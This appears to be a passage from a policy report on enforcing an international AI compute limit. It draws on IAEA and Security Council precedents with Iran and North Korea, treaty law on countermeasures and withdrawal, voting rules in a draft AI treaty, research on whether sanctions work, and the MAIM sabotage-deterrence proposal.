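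National law is even harder to enforce against a government that runs the project itself. National laws often exempt the state's own activities. For example, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful federal activity". In a country with independent courts and a free press, a judge or a whistleblower might still stop an illegal government project. Where the government also controls the courts, the officials who could seize the chips work for the government that is breaking the law.

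## Treaty responses: legal grounds, votes and automatic penalties

When a government protects a company that broke the limit, or runs the project itself, other states have to respond from outside. A treaty can set out what they may lawfully do and who decides whether to do it. The choice of decision-maker matters because a powerful violator may have a seat on the body that would have to punish it.

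### Why inspectors report and governments respond

The IAEA can inspect a state's nuclear sites, but it can do little about what it finds. Its inspectors report to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state has broken its safeguards obligations. It can suspend the agency's assistance to the state and call for the return of materials the agency has supplied. It can also recommend suspending the state's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every member state has a seat. Stronger penalties are up to the UN Security Council, which Roberts calls the "court of last resort" for several arms control treaties. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members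 (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against.

Iran has been through this procedure twice. The first time, the Board found it in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The first sanctions came in December 2006, fifteen months after the Board's finding.

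The second time, the case took almost fifteen months just to reach the Council. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Reporting this to the Council required another resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but there is no deadline, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times the Board put off reporting. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. By then Israel and the United States had bombed the main enrichment plants, and Iran was refusing to let inspectors back in.

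The Council met on 27 October. Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda but lost 11 to 2, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Permanent members can veto penalties but not procedural decisions like this one. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), had called the referral "an exercise in futility".

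There are still good reasons to keep inspectors from imposing penalties. Inspectors need access, and a state is more likely to admit them if their report can't by itself trigger trade sanctions. The governments that have to carry out sanctions will also want a say in them. Finally, inspectors can establish that a register omits 40 chips, but judging whether that breach is serious enough for an embargo rather than a warning depends on matters outside their expertise.

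Separate bodies can also correct each other's mistakes. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States had used the claim in its case against Iraq, and an agency under American control might have found that claim harder to contradict. The correction did not prevent the invasion two weeks later.

The main drawback of separation is delay, and each stage also gives the violator another chance to bargain. After the 2026 referral, Iranian officials said they would accept inspections again, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, even though Iran already owed that access. A second body also corrects few errors if its members vote according to their alliances. Russia and China opposed Iran's referral at the Board and then opposed discussing it at the Council.

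A compute agreement could reduce the delay by letting the monitoring body take temporary measures and leaving lasting penalties to governments. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly does this. Its technical body can pause an approved training run that shows worrying results, and its Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. But these powers only adjust what compliant states may do, and neither would stop a state that ignored them.

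### What other states may lawfully do

A state generally needs no legal justification to stop selling chips to another state, end aid to it or expel its diplomats, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A response does need legal justification if it would break an obligation, for example under a trade agreement or the compute treaty itself.

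One ground is material breach, under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Training a model far above the ceiling would clearly qualify, while filing a register two days late would not.

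Article 60 gives the other members of a multilateral treaty three options. By unanimous agreement, they can suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only in their relations with the violator. A member that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every member's position, any of them can suspend its own obligations. The International Law Commission drafted this last option with disarmament treaties in mind.

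Suspension works badly for a compute limit. A government can stop sharing inspection data with the violator alone, but if it suspends the ceiling and trains a forbidden model, it threatens every other member as well. In Iklé's terms, suspension is a restorative measure, and it does not stop the violator's training run. It may also free the violator from inspections. The Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice of a suspension, except in cases of special urgency, and a large training run can finish well before then.

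Countermeasures are usually more suitable, because the treaty stays in force. A state might freeze the violator's central bank reserves or hold back goods that a trade agreement obliges it to deliver. Articles 49 to 53 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the limits:

- The purpose must be to make the violator stop and repair the harm, and not to punish it.
- The measure must be in proportion to the injury, and as far as possible the state taking it must be able to reverse it.
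- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The injured state must first ask the violator to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent measures to protect its rights without the notice and the offer.
- It must end the measure once the violator has complied.

A response to a treaty breach can be unlawful if it is disproportionate. Hungary broke its treaty obligations by withdrawing from a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, which then diverted 80% to 90% of the Danube's water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion went too far to count as a lawful countermeasure.

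For a compute agreement, the rule on reversibility makes refusing to renew chip licences a better countermeasure than a kill switch that destroys the chips. The rule on ending a countermeasure is harder to apply. A government that halts its training run halfway has stopped the breach. But if it finishes the run, other states might say that complying means deleting the model, and nobody can verify that every copy is gone. States could then disagree for years about whether the countermeasures must end. The treaty could avoid some of these disputes by defining what a violator must do after finishing a model, such as surrendering the cluster and accepting permanent inspectors.

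A treaty can also specify which benefits a violator loses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used such a clause to suspend Syria's voting rights, and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves room for these clauses. A compute agreement could cut off a violator's chip deliveries and its access to data centres in other member states. Members would not need to argue about proportionality during the crisis, because the violator accepted the penalty when it joined. But the penalty only works on members that value the benefits, and a country with its own chip industry may not value them much.

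### Can uninjured states join in?

The 2001 articles give an "injured" state the right to take countermeasures. The injured state is obvious when one country withholds a payment it owes another, but less obvious when a country trains a forbidden model, because it may not have harmed anyone yet.

Other states can still demand that a violator stop if the obligation protects a shared interest. Whether they can also take countermeasures is disputed. The Commission found state practice too sparse and inconsistent to settle the question, so Article 54 only preserves these states' right to take "lawful measures", which may or may not include countermeasures.

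One of the Commission's examples is from 1998, when European governments decided to ban Yugoslav airlines because of the repression in Kosovo. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, which Britain at first intended to give. It then banned the flights immediately, arguing that President Milošević had forfeited the right to insist on the notice. Western states went much further in 2022, when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Many lawyers regard the freeze as a countermeasure by uninjured states, though the governments mostly avoided that label. Critics of such measures worry that powerful states will appoint themselves enforcers and choose their targets selectively.

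Members of a compute agreement might be able to avoid this dispute. Under Article 42, a breach injures every member if it radically changes the position of all of them, the same test Article 60 uses for disarmament treaties. Each member limits its own AI development because the others do, so a large forbidden run plausibly meets the test, though a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP in a small country might not. The drafters could add a sentence saying that any breach of the training ceiling injures every member. This would take little effort and would especially help small suppliers, which may hesitate to act without a clear legal right.

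### Leaving the treaty, or never joining it

Arms control treaties usually let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The draft treaty uses this formula, so each government judges its own reasons. Leaving does not cancel earlier breaches. The obligations also continue until the notice period ends, so a member that gave the required 12 months' notice and began a forbidden run the next day would be in breach.

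Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council that February, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

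Scher and colleagues cite those sanctions as a precedent for their rule that a state remains subject to "Protective Actions" after it leaves the treaty. The draft uses this term for sabotage, seizure and military strikes. But the UN Security Council's authority over North Korea came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had accepted, and did not depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft treaty's Executive Council would have no comparable authority over a state that had left.

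A treaty can't impose obligations on a state that never joined unless that state consents. The draft allows Protective Actions against non-members as well as members. Members promise one another not to retaliate for these actions, but non-members have made no such promise.

Members can still restrict their own trade with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned imports of those chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. It exempted states that could show they were following the rules anyway, so a state could avoid the bans without joining. Every country has since joined, partly because of the bans and partly because a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals by how dangerous they are. Since 2000 it has barred members from selling outsiders chemicals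 on its second list, while sales of those on its third list require a certificate from the buyer's government.

A chip agreement could copy both features, for instance by selling chips freely to an outsider that let inspectors into its data centres. An outsider that belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) might challenge the restrictions there. The agreement's members could invoke the WTO's exception for essential security interests, though WTO panels have been willing to review such claims since 2019. A challenge would take years, so the restrictions could have much of their effect before a ruling.

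### Who has to act to block a penalty

Voting rules differ most in who can prevent a penalty. Suppose a council has fifteen members, five of them permanent, like the Security Council, and each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a penalty. The table shows the probability of a penalty under four rules, both in this case and if one permanent member were certain to oppose it.

| Rule | What blocks the penalty | Chance of a penalty | With one permanent member opposed |
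|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member objects | 21% | 0% |
| Veto | A permanent member objects, or seven members withhold their votes | 59% | 0% |
| Simple majority | Eight members refuse | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Snapback | Nine members vote to stop it and no permanent member objects | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real governments vote in blocs, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the zeros would still apply to any great power that protected itself or an ally. Great powers know this, so they rarely join a body that can penalise them by majority vote. The IAEA's Board is an exception partly because it has little power to punish.

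Snapback prevents a permanent member from vetoing the return of an existing penalty, because the council votes on whether to continue relief from it. The penalty returns unless that vote passes, and any permanent member that wants the penalty back can veto the relief.

### The snapback against Iran

Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, contained such a procedure. Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

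The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. An automatic penalty can still fail if members dispute who has the right to trigger it.

France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They had until 18 October, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. It needed nine votes and got four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. A week later nine members voted against a Russian-Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September, including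 an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets.

Russia and China say the snapback never legally happened. Russia argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments by imposing unilateral sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* reports that, in a March 2026 meeting, both countries also blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. They maintain that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, which ended the remaining restrictions. Britain answers that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

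Britain seems to have the better reading of the text, which Russia and China accepted in 2015, but their objection has some basis in law. In 1971 the International Court of Justice said a party that fails to fulfil its own obligations can't keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. France replied that it had never violated the deal. There is no court or committee whose answer both sides would accept.

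Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have obstructed the bodies that oversee them. Snapback revived the 1737 Committee, which is supposed to report to the Council on the sanctions every 90 days. In December 2025 the Council's president warned that setting up the committee would be difficult because it needed consensus, according to Iran Daily's *UNSC president*. By September 2026 it still had no chair and could not work. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China had also rejected all eight experts proposed for a panel to investigate violations (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

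On 17 September the United States proposed extending that panel's mandate for another year, although the panel had never had any members. Eleven countries voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. China's ambassador said the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026). On 2 December Iran objected to a new UN report on the resolution on the same grounds (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

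The snapback therefore restored the sanctions for governments that recognise it but changed little for the others. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of receiving Iranian drones. Even so, the Europeans could not have got this result through an ordinary resolution, because Russia and China would have vetoed it.

### The North Korean panel

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of another UN panel, which had monitored the sanctions on North Korea for 14 years. Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the panel's last report had documented Russia's own violations of those sanctions.

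The sanctions stayed in force because the Council had set no end date, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel's mandate, however, expired each year unless the Council renewed it, so a veto of the renewal ended the panel. In both cases, the veto favours the outcome that follows if the Council does nothing.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later formed their own team to monitor the North Korean sanctions. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a similar team as a possibility for Iran. Such a team can keep collecting evidence, but governments that already distrust its members are unlikely to accept its findings.

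The WTO has had the same trouble with appointments. Its members adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so a losing country can't block a ruling alone. But the United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing country can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the body has no judges to hear the appeal.

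A compute agreement with automatic penalties would need the same protection for the people who administer those penalties. Its monitoring mandates could continue until members vote to end them. The chair could rotate in alphabetical order, and a nominated expert could take office unless two-thirds of the members objected within ten days.

### The draft AI treaty against a great power

Article XI of the draft treaty covers disputes between members. A government with a concern notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate and decide whether there was a violation. It can then demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

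If one of the Council's two initial members, the United States and China, announced a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s and the other objected the same day, the violator's explanation would be due on day five. The draft sets no deadline for the Council after that. The violator could also block any decision, because decisions need consensus and the draft has no rule excluding the accused. Article XI would almost certainly produce no penalty, either within a month or later.

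A treaty response might work against a smaller country. If Washington and Beijing agreed, the Council could order the country to hand over its chips on day six. It could also call a challenge inspection, which requires the host to open the site within 24 hours. But the host has to approve the inspectors, so it could stall.

By contrast, Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to. The member should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless the matter is urgent. A training run that ends in 29 days is surely urgent. The member doesn't need the Council's permission to act. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it may delay publication for security reasons.

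The Council reviews the action afterwards, but again by consensus. A great power could therefore block a finding that its action was unnecessary or disproportionate, just as it could block a finding that it broke the compute limit. Smaller members can't block either finding because they don't sit on the Council. Article XII would allow a response to a great power on the first day, but it leaves the decision to whichever government is willing to confront that power.

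Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, so the treaty should spell out the conditions. But Article XI's short deadlines give governments little reason to wait for a ruling that the accused can veto.

The obvious remedy is to exclude the accused from the vote, as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe did in 1992 when it suspended Yugoslavia by "consensus minus one". On a council of two, this would leave the accuser to decide alone, so the rule makes sense only if the Council grows, as the draft allows. With seven members, for example, the treaty could require five votes from the six members not accused, so that neither the violator's rival nor a single ally of the violator could control the outcome. Washington and Beijing might refuse to join on those terms.

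### Graduated responses to doubtful evidence

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to unclear evidence. The verifying side can ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious facility or staff more closely. Next, it can use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting people rather than automated programs examine the suspect's declarations. In extreme cases, it can demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Finally, the enforcing parties can impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

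Only the last step is a penalty, meant to deter a government from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. Suppose each violation is worth 30 to the violator, the full penalty is 200, and the evidence is never better than 40% certain. A treaty that requires 80% certainty would never punish any of them, so ten violations would yield 300. If it instead imposed 40% of the penalty each time, the violator would lose 80 per violation, for a net loss of 50. But innocent governments would also be penalized whenever the evidence happened to look bad, so partial penalties should probably be mild and easy to refund.

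The list has no deadlines and doesn't specify who would decide. If clarification took five days and the next two steps a week each, the demand to switch off the chips would come on day 19. A 29-day run would then be about two-thirds complete, and its developers could continue from a saved copy elsewhere. For a large run, the pause would have to come before the investigation.

A great power could refuse at any step. Refusing to pause would at least remove most of the ambiguity, because it would be an open violation. But these steps were designed for doubtful cases, and none would stop a great power that had already announced what it was doing.

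### A faster snapback

Snapback comes closest of these procedures to producing a collective penalty against a great power within a month. But the snapback against Iran took 30 days from notification to sanctions, one day longer than the run in the example. A compute agreement would need a much shorter period, perhaps three days.

A short period leaves little time to catch mistakes, so it matters who can start it. If any of seven council members could do so alone, and each had a 5% chance a year of making a false accusation, the chance of at least one false accusation a year would be 30%. Requiring two members to make the same accusation would reduce that to below 5% if they judged independently. A finding by the technical body could also start the period, as could a refusal to admit inspectors, which is easy to prove. The first penalties should be ones that members can undo quickly, such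 as stopping chip deliveries and suspending cloud contracts.

A violator's allies might refuse to recognise the penalty, as Russia and China did with Iran. Their refusal matters less if only a few countries are needed to enforce it. Iran could keep trading with any government that ignored the sanctions, but a government without advanced chip factories can't replace Taiwan's chips or the Netherlands' lithography machines. If the main supplier countries wrote the automatic cut-off into their export laws in advance, it could take effect without another vote in the treaty's council. A great power that already had enough chips to finish its training run would still finish it, and the other members would have to decide whether to go further.

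## Sanctions and force against openly defiant states

When a state defies a treaty body and already has the chips, other governments can still impose broad economic sanctions, sabotage the project or attack it. No state has faced any of these for exceeding an AI compute limit, since no such limit is in force. The evidence comes from older disputes, most usefully those over nuclear weapons.

### How often sanctions succeed

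Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott assembled the best-known data on sanctions for their book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demands and again on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, and 40 cases, about a third, qualified. The third edition draws on 174 case studies and reports a similar overall rate. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, but only about three times in ten when the aim was to weaken a country's military.

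Political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five of them, about 4% of all the cases.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the demanded concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
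| Indeterminate | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

Pape gives three reasons for the failures. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, capable governments find substitutes for the missing goods, and unpopular rulers shift the burden onto their opponents. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions work on their own, so he did not count cases in which the target gave in to sanctions and troops together. A government that plans to use both would learn more from the original figures. A 2020 study cited by the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) found that sanctions achieve their goals about 30% of the time, which is close to the original rate.

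Neither count is a good guide to chip controls. Pape defines sanctions as economic pain meant to change a government's mind. He treats a "strategic embargo", which withholds critical goods to slow a military programme, as a different strategy. An embargo on AI chips can succeed even if the target never changes its mind.

### The cases nobody sees

Both counts also leave out governments that gave in before anyone imposed sanctions. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede when they are threatened. Most successes should therefore come before sanctions are imposed. Later research that included threats found that threats often work.

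Suppose 100 governments want to train a forbidden model. Eighty fear sanctions and drop the idea. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions later persuade three of them to stop. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would study just those 20 governments, 17 of which were indifferent to the penalty. The researcher would report a 15% success rate, although the policy had stopped 83 of the 100 projects.

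In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested this idea on nuclear programmes, using worldwide statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller found that countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start a programme after the US Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made sanctions much more credible. The states that still tried were mostly isolated ones with less to lose, and sanctions seldom stopped them.

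Miller's 2018 book quantifies the second finding. Sanctions ended three of 22 programmes that were already under way, or 14%, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Fuhrmann also explains that, in Miller's account, imposed sanctions can work when they surprise the target. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the American laws made sanctions likely. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced broader international sanctions than they had expected. In the payoff model, these governments had underestimated q or L.

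Announcing penalties in advance should help a compute agreement deter more governments, but a government that violates the agreement anyway has already taken those penalties into account. Members would then have to go beyond what they had announced to change its mind. They may still want to impose sanctions they expect to fail, because letting one violator off would weaken the threat to everyone else.

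Sanctions may not fully explain the decline in new programmes. Other reviewers in the roundtable point out that suppliers began restricting exports of nuclear technology in the same period, and that the Soviet Union was also working to stop the bomb's spread. Miller's results held up, though, after he accounted for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If the pattern carries over to AI, the threat of sanctions should work on most countries, since most depend on American technology for advanced computing. It should work least well on the United States, which is unlikely to sanction itself, and on China as its chip industry grows.

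### North Korea

North Korea planned for isolation from the start. When it decided around 1980 to build a reactor at Yongbyon, it chose a design that used natural uranium and no heavy water, to minimize its dependence on foreign suppliers (Miller and Narang, *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, 2018).

Detection worked fairly well. North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992, and within months they found evidence that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. Enforcement was much harder. When North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China signaled that it would not support sanctions, because it feared that the regime might collapse and refugees might cross the border.

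By June 1994 the United States was considering an air strike on Yongbyon. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) recounts that South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with Washington not to attack. Former US president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and negotiated the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations.

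The freeze lasted about eight years. The United States delivered oil late, fell behind on the reactors and lifted few sanctions, while North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over the enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following January and tested its first bomb, with a yield of less than one kiloton, in October 2006.

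The Security Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test by limiting trade in arms and luxury goods, and it added more sanctions after later tests. It did not ban North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles or restrict its oil imports until August and September 2017. By then the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed that North Korea might have as many as 60 nuclear weapons. The bomb North Korea tested that September probably had a yield of more than 100 kilotons.

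The 2017 sanctions hurt North Korea. Its recorded exports fell by more than 80% the next year, and in February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the UN Security Council lifted the most important sanctions. Donald Trump turned the offer down. North Korea has since regained much of its trade with China and Russia. In November 2026 the IAEA, whose inspectors North Korea has shut out since 2009, reported that the country had finished the outside of another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant. Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, calls the country's nuclear status "absolute", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). But experts quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) say that North Korea wants recognition as a nuclear state partly so it can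 demand an end to the sanctions.

A government that keeps asking for sanctions relief is not immune to penalties. In the early 1990s, it seems a stronger response might have ended North Korea's indifference. Roberts mentions that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, believed sanctions had helped bring about the 1994 deal. North Korea also hid its enrichment work, which suggests that it feared discovery. But China's protection kept q low, and the heaviest sanctions, which were meant to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, came only after it had them, when an attack was too dangerous to contemplate.

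Researchers disagree about whether anyone could have stopped North Korea's nuclear program earlier. 38 North blames South Korea's refusal to risk a war. It reports that Kim Young-sam privately told an American diplomat years later that a strike would have left everyone better off. However, much of South Korea was within range of the North's artillery. Miller and Narang doubt that threats alone would have been enough. They think North Korea took the danger of an American attack seriously in both 1994 and 2003, but it accepted limits only in 1994, when Washington also offered rewards.

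Rewards can work on a government that no available penalty would stop. If a violation is worth 100 to the government and the expected penalty is 40, it expects a net gain of 60 from violating, so a reward of 70 makes compliance the better choice. However, the government must believe that it will receive the reward, and other governments may start their own programmes to be paid to stop.

### What bombing nuclear sites has achieved

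Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq lost its most visible route to plutonium, but it then set up a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the extent of that programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the raid made Iraq pursue nuclear weapons with a determination it had previously lacked.

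Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 went better. Israel said nothing in public, which let Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating without losing face, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. In a 2011 article, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War. They concluded that some had delayed the target's programme, but they were cautious about expecting the same result elsewhere.

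The attacks on Iran are the largest test so far. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with its heaviest conventional bombs. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been set back by months, while Israel believed the delay was several years, according to *American strikes only set Iran’s nuclear program back by months* (The Times of Israel, 2025).

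Before the war, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months (RBC-Ukraine's *US Intelligence says strikes failed to slow Iran nuclear program* (2026) relays the figure from Reuters). After the war, they estimated that it would need up to a year. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Two months later the estimate had not changed, partly because the attackers had concentrated on conventional military targets, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

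The main drawback of the bombing was the loss of inspections. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. It also can't account for more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

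In November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). A year later they could visit only the Bushehr power station. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says inspectors will not be allowed to see the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and Iran's conditions have been met. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), he suggests the agency wants to visit to judge how well American weapons worked.

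A strike can lengthen breakout time and still leave other governments with less time to respond. Suppose that before the strike a state needed five months to build a bomb and inspectors would have noticed within one, leaving other governments four months to act. If after the strike the state needs twelve months but intelligence agencies take nine to notice, other governments have three.

The bombing may have worked. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But satellites might miss a small plant in a tunnel, and some Iranian politicians now want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

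### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that major powers use the threat of such attacks to deter one another from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

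Despite the name, MAIM relies more on denial than on punishment. Under mutual assured destruction, an attacker achieves its aim and then dies in the retaliation. Under MAIM, the violator never gets its model. That could discourage a government that doesn't care about penalties. Let B be the value of the finished model, K the cost of the project and s the chance that sabotage stops it for good. The government goes ahead only if:

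(1 − s) × B > K

If the model is worth 100 and the project costs 20, sabotage has to succeed more than 80% of the time to make the project pointless. An attack that only delays the project for a few weeks hardly counts as a success, because the developer can resume from a saved copy.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a regime of mutual sabotage plausible, and perhaps the default, but notes that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't tell what its chips are computing, and a breakthrough in algorithms may leave no outward sign. A government could therefore miss a project it would want to sabotage, or start a conflict by mistaking an ordinary training run for one.

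Escalation is another worry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better AI-driven monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only missile strikes would be left, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". A hacker who corrupts a training run can deny it, and the victim can pretend that nothing happened, much as Assad did in 2007, but nobody can pretend that after a missile strike.

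Developers could also spread a training run over many sites. If a run used ten linked data centres of 10,000 chips each, an attack that destroyed one would slow the run by about a tenth. The threat of sabotage gives states a reason to build this way, just as the threat of air strikes gave Iran a reason to put its Fordow plant inside a mountain.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist anyway, and that careful maintenance could keep it from escalating. They suggest that rivals agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. These measures would help make projects visible and prevent accidental escalation. But the measures require a good deal of cooperation, and governments that could agree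 on them might also be able to agree on a compute limit. They also do less about dispersed training, since a state that wants to evade sabotage has no reason to put all its chips in one remote place.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A public promise to bomb any data centre that exceeds a limit could therefore break the Charter even if no attack follows, unless the force would be lawful self-defence or the Security Council had authorised it.

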